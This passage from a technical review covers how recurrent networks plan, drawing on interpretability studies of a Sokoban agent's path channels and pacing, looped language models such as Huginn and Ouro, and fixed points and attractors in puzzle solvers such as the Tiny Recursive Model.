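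| Study | What the researchers altered | Success | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Direction of a box | 49.3% | |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Direction of the agent | 7.1% | |
| Bush and colleagues (third layer) | Route of the agent | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Bush and colleagues (third layer) | Route of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 49.3 percent success rate includes attempts to make the agent ruin the level, for example by pushing a box against a wall, and those usually failed. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 82.5 percent for boxes and 20.7 percent for the agent. Steering was easier for Bush and colleagues, because the long route in their levels also led to a solution and because they repeated most of the intervention at every step. When Taufeeque and colleagues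 stopped intervening, the network usually computed a better plan and followed that instead.

A network can form this kind of plan without recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a feedforward ResNet, and a box probe on its activity reached 84.5 percent. But the ResNet computes its plan from scratch at every move, and its plan, unlike the DRC's, did not improve over successive steps.

### Walking in circles

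Taufeeque and colleagues held the DRC at the starting position for six extra steps, during which it updated its state but could not move. Its success rate on medium levels rose by 4.7 percent, and its plan became longer and more accurate. The extra time helped especially on levels where the agent would otherwise have pushed its first box too early. Bush and colleagues also found that the plan improved over 15 extra ticks. During training, their agent began to benefit from extra time around when its plan became readable.

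In normal play, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and argue that training favored it because it gives the plan time to develop. They report several kinds of evidence:

- Most cycles begin in the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push can do the most damage.
- At the start of a cycle, the box probe's F1 score averaged 51 percent, compared with 68 percent at matched times outside cycles. It then rose by 0.96 points per step, against 0.60 outside cycles.
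- Six forced waiting steps at the start eliminated about 75 percent of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in 60 percent of levels or more.
- New networks that could wait more cheaply than they could move spent about as many steps in cycles, but more of these steps were waits.

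The interventions are good evidence that most pacing serves to give the network more computation, though some cycles may be accidental. It is less clear that the network represents a decision to wait, since a probe for whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 score of only 31 percent.

Pacing also differs from the maze agents' limit cycles, in which the hidden state returned to where it had been. When the Sokoban agent paces, the board returns to an earlier position, but the hidden state changes to represent a better plan.

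### Building a path from both ends

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the same network makes its plan. The hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number per square. The researchers labeled 59 of them as path channels, which directly represent future moves of the boxes, the agent or both. For example, a high value in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. Most of the other channels represent the next step or the positions of targets, or have no clear meaning.

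Taufeeque and colleagues tested the labels by erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, which lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Erasing 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent, and erasing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3 percent of cases, and editing the agent channels did so in 53.2 percent. Both rates were higher than those achieved with the probes. The researchers think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

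The kernels between these channels build the plan as follows:

1. Kernels that respond to the board mark possible first moves at the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. Forward kernels copy a move to the next square in its direction, and backward kernels copy it to the square before. Weaker kernels add turns, so a path mostly bends where it can't continue straight.
3. Walls, targets and boxes contribute negative values that stop the path from running on.
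4. If a path hits an obstacle, the same extension kernels carry negative values back along it. This erases the last part of the path and lets another one develop.
5. At each square, the channels for different directions inhibit one another until one wins.
6. The agent channels copy the box's path, shifted to the squares from which the agent has to push. Other channels then extract the next step.

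Bush and colleagues had already suspected a search from both ends after watching the decoded plans grow, and the weights now show how it works. For step 4, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at a wall positive, and the plan ran straight through the wall. When they repeated this on cases from 512 levels, the neighboring part of the plan survived 85 percent of the time in channels for moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The rate was only 49 percent in channels for the next 10 steps, perhaps because negative values there also have other functions.

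The two sets of channels are useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network keeps the later move in a long-term channel, where the inhibition doesn't affect it, until the first box has passed.

### A small path by hand

Suppose a 4-by-4 room is surrounded by walls, and each square is named by its row and column. A box is at (2, 2), the target is at (4, 4), and a pillar occupies (3, 3). The box's two shortest routes to the target are down twice then right twice, and right twice then down twice.

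| Stage | Down, then right | Right, then down |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "Down" at (2, 2), "right" at (4, 3) | "Right" at (2, 2), "down" at (3, 4) |
| One extension adds | "Down" at (3, 2), "right" at (4, 2) | "Right" at (2, 3), "down" at (2, 4) |

Both routes are complete after one extension because each grew from both ends. Another extension would put "down" at (4, 2), but the wall below cancels it.

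The routes compete at (2, 2), where "down" and "right" are both active. Let d and r be their values, and suppose that at each update

d → 1.5d − r + 0.25

r → 1.5r − d + 0.25

with both values kept between 0 and 1. (The weights are invented, and the real competition involves many channels.) If d starts at 0.6 and r at 0.5, they go to 0.65 and 0.4, then to 0.825 and 0.2, then to 1 and 0. "Down" has won, and the extension kernels can clear away the rest of the other route.

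The system has two attractors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a saddle at (0.5, 0.5). The difference between d and r grows by a factor of 2.5 per update, while their average returns toward 0.5. On a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same kind of competition settle within the first two steps. When they removed the kernels between "down" and "right", both routes stayed active.

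The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route connects first, not because anything in this process measures length. To check this, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one still had two.

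This may explain why Taufeeque and colleagues failed in 2024 to find a number that gave the value of each candidate plan. They concluded with low confidence that the network does not compare whole plans. The later account doesn't require such a number, because the strength of the activity along a path serves a similar purpose.

### When the path is too long

On a 40-by-40 board, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. If each one-square extension of the plan passed on 80 percent of a move's strength, only 3.5 percent would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 80 percent to 96, leaving 54 percent after the same distance. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by this factor. On winding levels of adjustable size, this increased the largest board the network could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. With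 a factor of 1.4, a plan on a 40-by-40 board got stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere changed chaotically.

The account could predict a repair, which is good evidence that it is right about what it covers. Four more networks with different starting weights also had path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same clear pattern of inhibition. But the account doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Small, irrelevant changes to a level can also change which plan the agent chooses, for unknown reasons.

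### Carrying the plan over to the next move

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) used Bush and colleagues' probes on new Sokoban agents that run through their layers only once per move. A two-layer agent's plan was less complete than a four-layer agent's at first, but it caught up within a few moves, and the two agents performed almost equally well. This fits the idea that the smaller agent continues its planning from one move to the next.

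*HRM-Agent* (Dang and Rawlinson, 2025) directly tested the effect of carrying the state over, though in mazes rather than Sokoban. The agent has to reach a goal while doors open and close at random. It builds on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which updates a recurrent state many times before it answers. One version starts each round of updates from the final state of the previous move, and the other starts from the same random vector every time. Both reached about 99 percent of goals. In the randomly generated mazes, the version that carried its state over learned faster in four of five training runs.

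At each update, Dang and Rawlinson measured how far the state was from its value at the end of the round. When the state was carried over, it started closer to that value, though less so if a door had just changed. They also report faster convergence in the random mazes. They take this as a sign that the agent reuses its earlier plan.

That may be true, but the measurement is weak evidence for it. The distance to the final state is zero at the last update by definition, so it would fall even if the state were still moving. Successive boards are usually similar, so their final states should be similar too, whether or not they contain a plan. Starting closer to the final state can also look like faster convergence. If every update halves the distance, a state that starts ten times closer gets equally close a little over three updates sooner, at the same rate of convergence. Starting closer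 saved no computation in this experiment, because the number of updates was fixed. Decoding the path from the state, as in Sokoban, would show whether a plan carries over.

### What convergence adds

A recurrent network can settle into a fixed state and still give the wrong answer. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) studied two networks trained to draw the route through small mazes. Given 3,000 iterations, one solved every larger maze of the same kind, though its state usually ended up alternating between two points. The other reached a fixed point on every maze they checked, but made mistakes on the large ones. Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between how the state ended up and whether the answer was right. The output can stay the same while the state alternates, because the difference between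 the two points doesn't affect the readout.

More time does not always help in Sokoban either. The average benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 waiting steps, and the network solved one level with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more.

A settled plan keeps the agent consistent, which matters because the agent carries out the plan one move at a time. On a test level with two equally good routes, the agent walked three steps right, came back and went left. When Taufeeque and colleagues wrote one of the routes into the agent's state on the first step, it followed that route to the end.

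### Fixed points for whole plans

The explanation of the Sokoban network came from probes, interventions and reading the weights, and a search for fixed points played little part. The board layout is part of the input, so each level has its own flow field, which changes with every push. Fixed points found for one level would not carry over to the next, whereas the network uses the same kernels at every square of every level.

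A low-dimensional projection would also lose most of the plan. With 64 playable squares and five possible labels for each (four directions or none), there are more than 10⁴⁴ ways to label the board. Few of these are sensible plans, but two or three dimensions couldn't distinguish even those. A low-dimensional projection works for a single square, where two directions compete.

A different weakness of probes is that someone has to guess what to look for. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' question, but not their results. The teams recovered 75.8 percent of the findings on average, but missed that the plan grows from both ends. Other AI systems recovered between 6 and 19 percent, apparently because they chose unsuitable labels early.

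Fixed points can still be useful in a high-dimensional state if each unit has a known meaning. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network in which each neuron represents a certain place after a certain number of moves. Two neurons excite each other if they represent successive times and places one move apart, and inhibit each other if they represent different places at the same time. Given the current location and the rewards, the network settles at a fixed point that represents a whole path. If two paths are equally good, it settles at one fixed point on some trials and at the other on the rest. Recurrent networks that Jensen and colleagues trained on planning tasks with changing rewards learned the same solution. Whether prefrontal cortex works this way remains to be tested.

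Such a network needs a separate copy of the map for every future time step, so 50 moves on a board with 64 squares would take 3,200 neurons. The Sokoban network needs far fewer because it stores a direction at each square, without the exact time of the move. The direction is enough until two moves need the same square, when the long-term channels keep the later move.

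## Language models that reason in a loop

Language models usually work through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps. A looped language model can do part of this work before it writes anything, because it passes its hidden state through the same layers several times for each token. Each pass acts as a time step, like the Sokoban agent's ticks. The input text stays constant while the loop runs, so we can look for the loop's fixed points.

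A typical looped model has three parts. A few ordinary layers, the prelude, turn the text into a set of vectors, e. A block of layers then updates the hidden state h again and again:

h_(t+1) = R(h_t, e)

After the last loop, a few final layers, called the coda, turn the state into a prediction of the next token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two prelude layers, four looped layers and two coda layers, so running 32 loops applies 132 layers. Ouro, from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has no prelude or coda. Its 1.4-billion-parameter version runs all 24 of its layers four times.

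*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that looping improves performance on reasoning tasks much more than on memorization tasks, which is part of its appeal. But looping takes more time and memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard implementations store a separate record of the text for every loop.

The two models also receive the prompt differently. In Ouro, the prompt enters only through the starting state, while Huginn receives e again on every pass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) calls the first a carry loop and the second a re-read loop. For example, with a single variable, the re-read loop h → 0.5h + e settles at 2e from any starting state, so its fixed point depends on the prompt. The carry loop h → 0.5h starts at e and shrinks to zero for any e. The usual eigenvalue rule applies to loops without re-reading, as *Stability and Generalization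 in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains, so once a carry loop has settled at an attracting fixed point, the only information it retains about the prompt is which fixed point it reached.

### Running four models for 128 loops

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained models settle. The researchers gave four models 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and ran each model for 128 loops. The four included Retrofitted Llama, an ordinary language model that other researchers had converted into a looped one, and Parcae, a looped model whose designers constrained it to be stable.

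| Model | Looped layers | Typical loops in training | Reads the prompt in every loop | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | No |
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama 1B | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |

For each layer, they measured the distance between its output at loop r and its output at loop 128. Three models came close to their final states within a few loops, while Ouro kept drifting. Like Dang and Rawlinson's measure, this distance has to reach zero at loop 128, so the early drop is more informative. They also measured the change from one loop to the next. This change became small even in Ouro, but small steps don't guarantee convergence. If step n has length 1/n and all the steps point the same way, the steps shrink toward zero while the total distance grows without limit.

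The layers of a settled block can still produce different outputs. Suppose a block has two layers, where A computes 0.5x + 1 and B computes 0.5x. The block then computes 0.25x + 0.5, and its fixed point is 2/3. From there, A moves the state to 4/3 and B returns it to 2/3 in every loop. Each layer's output stays at its own fixed point, and the state cycles between them. Blayney and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of layers, and they observed such cycles in the three models that settled. Unlike the limit cycles found in the maze agents, these cycles are completed within a single loop, so the state is constant when recorded once per loop.

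They also prove that a layer's attention pattern, which determines how it combines information from different tokens, can change between loops by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input. Each layer therefore repeats the same operation as the state settles. In Huginn, the representations became more useful for answering multiple-choice questions over about the first 10 loops, then stopped improving.

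Even in Huginn, the state does not always settle. Geiping and colleagues noticed that for some tokens it orbits or keeps sliding in one direction. Blayney and colleagues estimate that this happens for about 0.02 percent of tokens in GSM8K, rising to 0.14 percent after a long prompt that describes the model's character. Both figures depend on thresholds they chose by eye. This motion is more persistent in some other looped networks. In *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026), some small networks were still moving on bounded orbits after 20,000 loops, so there was no resting state at which to compute a Jacobian.

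What makes a model settle? In untrained 12-layer networks, re-reading the prompt led to fixed points in most designs, and no design settled without it. Ouro's way of rescaling its activity prevented settling even with re-reading. For designs that don't rescale the state between layers, we can write the update as

h_(t+1) = Ah_t + Be + nonlinear terms

Without re-reading, A is the identity matrix, so the linear part keeps the old state in full and whatever the layers add can accumulate. Blayney and colleagues tested this by training small versions of Parcae, with at most 16 loops, in which A was a single number, ρ, between 0.25 and 1. With ρ at 1, the state kept growing past 16 loops and the model's predictions got worse. With ρ at 0.25, the state and the predictions both stayed steady up to 128 loops. This is much better evidence than the comparison between Ouro and the other models, which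 differ in many ways at once. However, the experiment tested text prediction, and the researchers leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

### When more loops lower accuracy

Ideally, a user could give a looped model more loops for a harder question. With Ouro this backfires. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, measured its accuracy on GSM8K, along with that of two versions that they trained further on math problems:

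| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 76.88% | 75.21% | 58.23% |
| With ordinary further training | 76.04% | 80.06% | 60.05% |
| With STARS | 75.89% | 81.96% | 74.45% |

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues trained a single transformer layer on four-digit addition, looping it four times. The result depended on where the layer rescaled its activity. When it rescaled only the input to its calculation and added the result to the old state, accuracy lasted somewhat beyond four loops, but the state kept growing and accuracy eventually collapsed. When it rescaled the sum instead, the state stayed within bounds but settled at values that gave wrong answers. They describe this as a trade-off between effectiveness and stability.

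STARS, their training method, is meant to provide both. It randomly varies the number of loops and adds a penalty on |Jv|², where J is the Jacobian at the current state and v is a rough estimate of the direction that J amplifies most. A small value means that disturbances shrink from one loop to the next. On addition, the model converged quickly to a stable fixed point and stayed at 100 percent accuracy however long it ran, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

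On math problems, STARS slowed the decline but did not stop it. Training used between 1 and 16 loops, usually fewer than eight, so the model had some exposure to eight loops and the remaining drop needs another explanation. Varying the number of loops also helped by itself, so the penalty on the Jacobian accounts for only part of the improvement.

### From 2.6 to 99.8 percent on hard Sudokus

Small puzzle solvers are easier to study because they write the whole solution at once and a computer can check it. The Tiny Recursive Model simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the design behind the maze agent HRM-Agent. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model as having only two layers, which alternately update a hidden state and a draft answer. Researchers usually test such models on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles, after training them on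 about 1,000 examples.

*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) builds up a similar solver one ingredient at a time. The table gives accuracy on new puzzles. A block is roughly one layer.

| Model | Blocks run per attempt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 42 different blocks, no loop | 42 | 2.6% |
| 2 blocks, looped 21 times | 42 | 32.6% |
| More loops, with weight updates along the way | 672 | 74.7% |
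| Two speeds of updating and learned stopping | 672 | 84.8% |
| Random starting states and noise during training | 672 | 86.4% |
| The same model with four times as many loops | 2,688 | 93.0% |
| The same model with 128 starting states | 2,688 for each | 99.8% |

The networks in the first two rows both solved about 94 percent of the training puzzles and did the same amount of computation. But the one without a loop had 21 times as many parameters and solved almost no new puzzles, so it had mostly memorized the training puzzles. The rise from 2.6 to 99.8 percent therefore has several causes, and about the last 13 points come from running the trained model for longer and from more starting states.

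Huang and colleagues argue that training shapes the flow field so that each puzzle's correct solution becomes an attractor. They track the residual, |f(z; x) − z|, the distance the hidden state z would move in the next update for puzzle x. Runs with smaller residuals were more often correct, and extra loops reduced both the residual and the error.

### Stable and wrong

A fixed point can be a wrong answer, because the equation f(z; x) = z does not include the rules of Sudoku. In the two-variable system from the beginning, suppose that (1, 1/2) represents the correct answer and (−1, −1/2) a wrong one. Both attractors have eigenvalues of −1, so the state settles equally fast at either, and the residual falls to zero in both cases. If the state starts in the wrong answer's basin, running the system for longer only brings it closer to that answer, but starting from a different state can help.

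In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that some runs of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model settled at fixed points with wrong answers. These answers broke the puzzle's rules in relatively few places, and small changes to them would have broken the rules in more. In successful runs on difficult puzzles, the error usually stayed level for many updates, then dropped to zero almost at once.

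They also found the reverse problem on puzzles with only one row or one cell missing. The model often reached the correct answer and then moved away from it, so that answer was not a fixed point. It held its answer on only about 75 percent of these puzzles, probably because it had trained only on hard ones. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training eliminated these failures and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0 to 59.9 percent. Altering the form of each puzzle and using several trained versions of the model to produce more guesses raised accuracy to 96.9 percent.

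The benefit of more guesses is easy to calculate. If a random starting state lies in the correct basin with probability p, at least one of B independent starts will succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^B

With p = 0.3, ten starts give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. If no correct attractor exists, p is zero and more starts don't help. The formula also assumes that we can recognize the successful run. For Sudoku, a program could check the rules, but Huang and colleagues wanted a method that would work without such a check. They pick the run with the smallest residual over its last three iterations. This works for their model because random starts and noise during training made convergence a good sign of correctness. For the ordinary Tiny Recursive Model, it could do worse than a majority vote, since a run that has settled at a wrong answer also has a small residual. *Simpler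 Tiny Recursive Models* mentions that another researcher took the answer of the run that stopped first and reached 97 percent.

### Traps and detours

A run that seems stuck may not be at an attractor. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* reports that the Tiny Recursive Model's failed runs level off at stable, high-error attractors, and that noise or repeated guesses help them escape. But in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the model for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share of 1,000 hard puzzles solved rose from 59.2 to 87.5 percent in one version and from 74.4 to 91.9 percent in the other, which means that more than two-thirds of the apparent failures were unfinished runs.

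In the runs that still failed, the hidden states kept moving strongly, whereas in solved runs the motion dropped sharply after the solution appeared. This conflicts with the idea that failed runs end at stable fixed points. The disagreement may come partly from what each study measured, because the error depends only on the decoded answer, which can stay equally wrong while the hidden state moves. Also, 512 steps are too few to tell whether a state will keep moving forever or settle after a few thousand more.

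Saddles may explain the long delays. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) varied the starting states of several looped models and found that tiny differences could enormously change the time to a solution. Slow runs lingered near answers that were almost correct, such as grids with a repeated digit or routes with a dead end. A saddle would have this effect. If its unstable direction has an eigenvalue of 1.2, a state that starts 0.001 from the saddle along this direction takes 38 steps to reach a distance of 1, and a state that starts 0.000001 away takes 76. After several saddles, two runs with nearly identical starts can have very different histories, even if they end at the same solution.

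Lai and colleagues then followed a small model as it was trained to solve systems of eight equations with eight unknowns, using arithmetic in which every number is 0, 1 or 2, so each system had 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong, and the state moved smoothly to a nearby one. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong fixed points lost their stability and became saddles, and the model suddenly began to solve the problems. This is a bifurcation, with the weights as the changing parameter. It may help reconcile the other findings, since the state could stay at a wrong answer permanently in one trained network but eventually leave the same answer in another.

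Even a solved state can amplify small disturbances in some directions at some steps. Krishna and colleagues found that in one model, a small disturbance along the direction in which the state was moving typically shrank to about 30 percent of its size or less in one step, while one along the most sensitive direction grew to about 27 times its size. Later steps undid this growth within 16 steps in that model, but it lasted longer in the other model. A state can still be stable after one large amplification if the next steps don't keep amplifying the same direction. Of the 875 puzzles that the first model solved, only 16 temporarily lost their solution.

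### Solving for the fixed point

If the loop is heading for a fixed point anyway, a program can solve for that point directly. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, do this in what they call Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer first proposes an output y₀. A smaller network T then refines it, and the model uses the y that satisfies

y = T(y, y₀)

The solver predicts where the sequence is heading from several previous attempts. It stops when the remaining change is small enough or it reaches a set limit, so the number of steps can differ between inputs. Training uses less memory because it needs only the fixed point and not the path to it, so the refining network's memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

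An Attractor Model with 27 million parameters solved 91.4 percent of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. A language model version with 770 million parameters outperformed an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as much text.

The name is slightly misleading, because a solver can also find fixed points that don't attract. The rule y → 3 − 2y has a fixed point at 1. Repeating the rule from 1.1 gives 0.8, 1.4 and 0.2, moving farther from 1 each time, but a solver that fits a line through two attempts finds 1 immediately. The search for saddles in the three-bit network also relied on solving for fixed points rather than following the flow. Calling the solution an attractor would still require checking the eigenvalues of T there.

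During training, the first network's proposals moved closer to the fixed point, until Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the solver with little loss of accuracy. This is convenient for users, but it limits what the fixed point explains. If an ordinary pass through the layers already ends near the answer, most of the computation happens in the first network rather than in the motion toward the fixed point, and we would have to look inside that network.

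### Agents whose memory is a growing text

Most language-model agents use ordinary transformers without a loop. From one turn to the next, such an agent's memory consists of the text so far and a cache of intermediate results for every token. Both grow with each new token, so an update can't return the state to itself, and there are no fixed points to find. An agent that discards its oldest text at some limit does have a bounded state, and its simplest attractors would be texts that repeat forever. State-space models such as Mamba keep a state of fixed size, but most agents don't use them.

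Huginn loops its layers, and its hidden state has a fixed size while it works on one token, but its cache still grows from token to token. The hidden state's fixed points can help explain how Huginn arrives at the next token, but not what an agent built on it would pursue over a hundred turns.

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step and the model uses each rule only once per token. We can still follow the model's activity from layer to layer as a trajectory, and such trajectories have revealed a rough order of operations. In the account that Blayney and colleagues build on, early layers mainly mix information between tokens, middle layers form representations that are useful for classifying the text, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token.

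They found that looped models tend to repeat this sequence in every loop. They measured how widely each layer spreads its attention and correlated these profiles with those of ordinary transformers. The average correlation was 0.89 for retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. Retrofitted Llama's high correlation is unsurprising because it began as an ordinary Llama, but Parcae and Ouro learned the sequence on their own. When they disabled a component of retrofitted Llama that produces extremely large activations, the resemblance disappeared, so the sequence seems to depend on those activations.

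The profiles were much the same for math problems and everyday sentences. They describe how a transformer processes text in general and reveal little about the task in a particular text, let alone which goal an agent has adopted.

A researcher could instead record the activity at the last token of every turn. This gives a trajectory with a fixed number of dimensions, but the recorded activity is not a complete state. Two agents could have the same activity at the end of a turn and then act differently because their earlier texts contain different instructions. A flow field fitted to these recordings would have the same problem as one fitted to recordings of a few neurons in a brain.

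None of these studies explains an agent's goals. The looped models answered questions and the puzzle solvers filled in grids, so the goal was the same on every trial. An experiment like the proposed goal swap in the maze would also be harder to interpret in a language-model agent, because the agent can reread its instructions at every turn. If a researcher changed the activity that represents the goal but left the text alone, the model might recover the original goal from the text one token later. Blayney and colleagues warn that reasoning in a loop is harder to interpret and control than written reasoning, and call for more research on this before anyone deploys such systems on a large scale.
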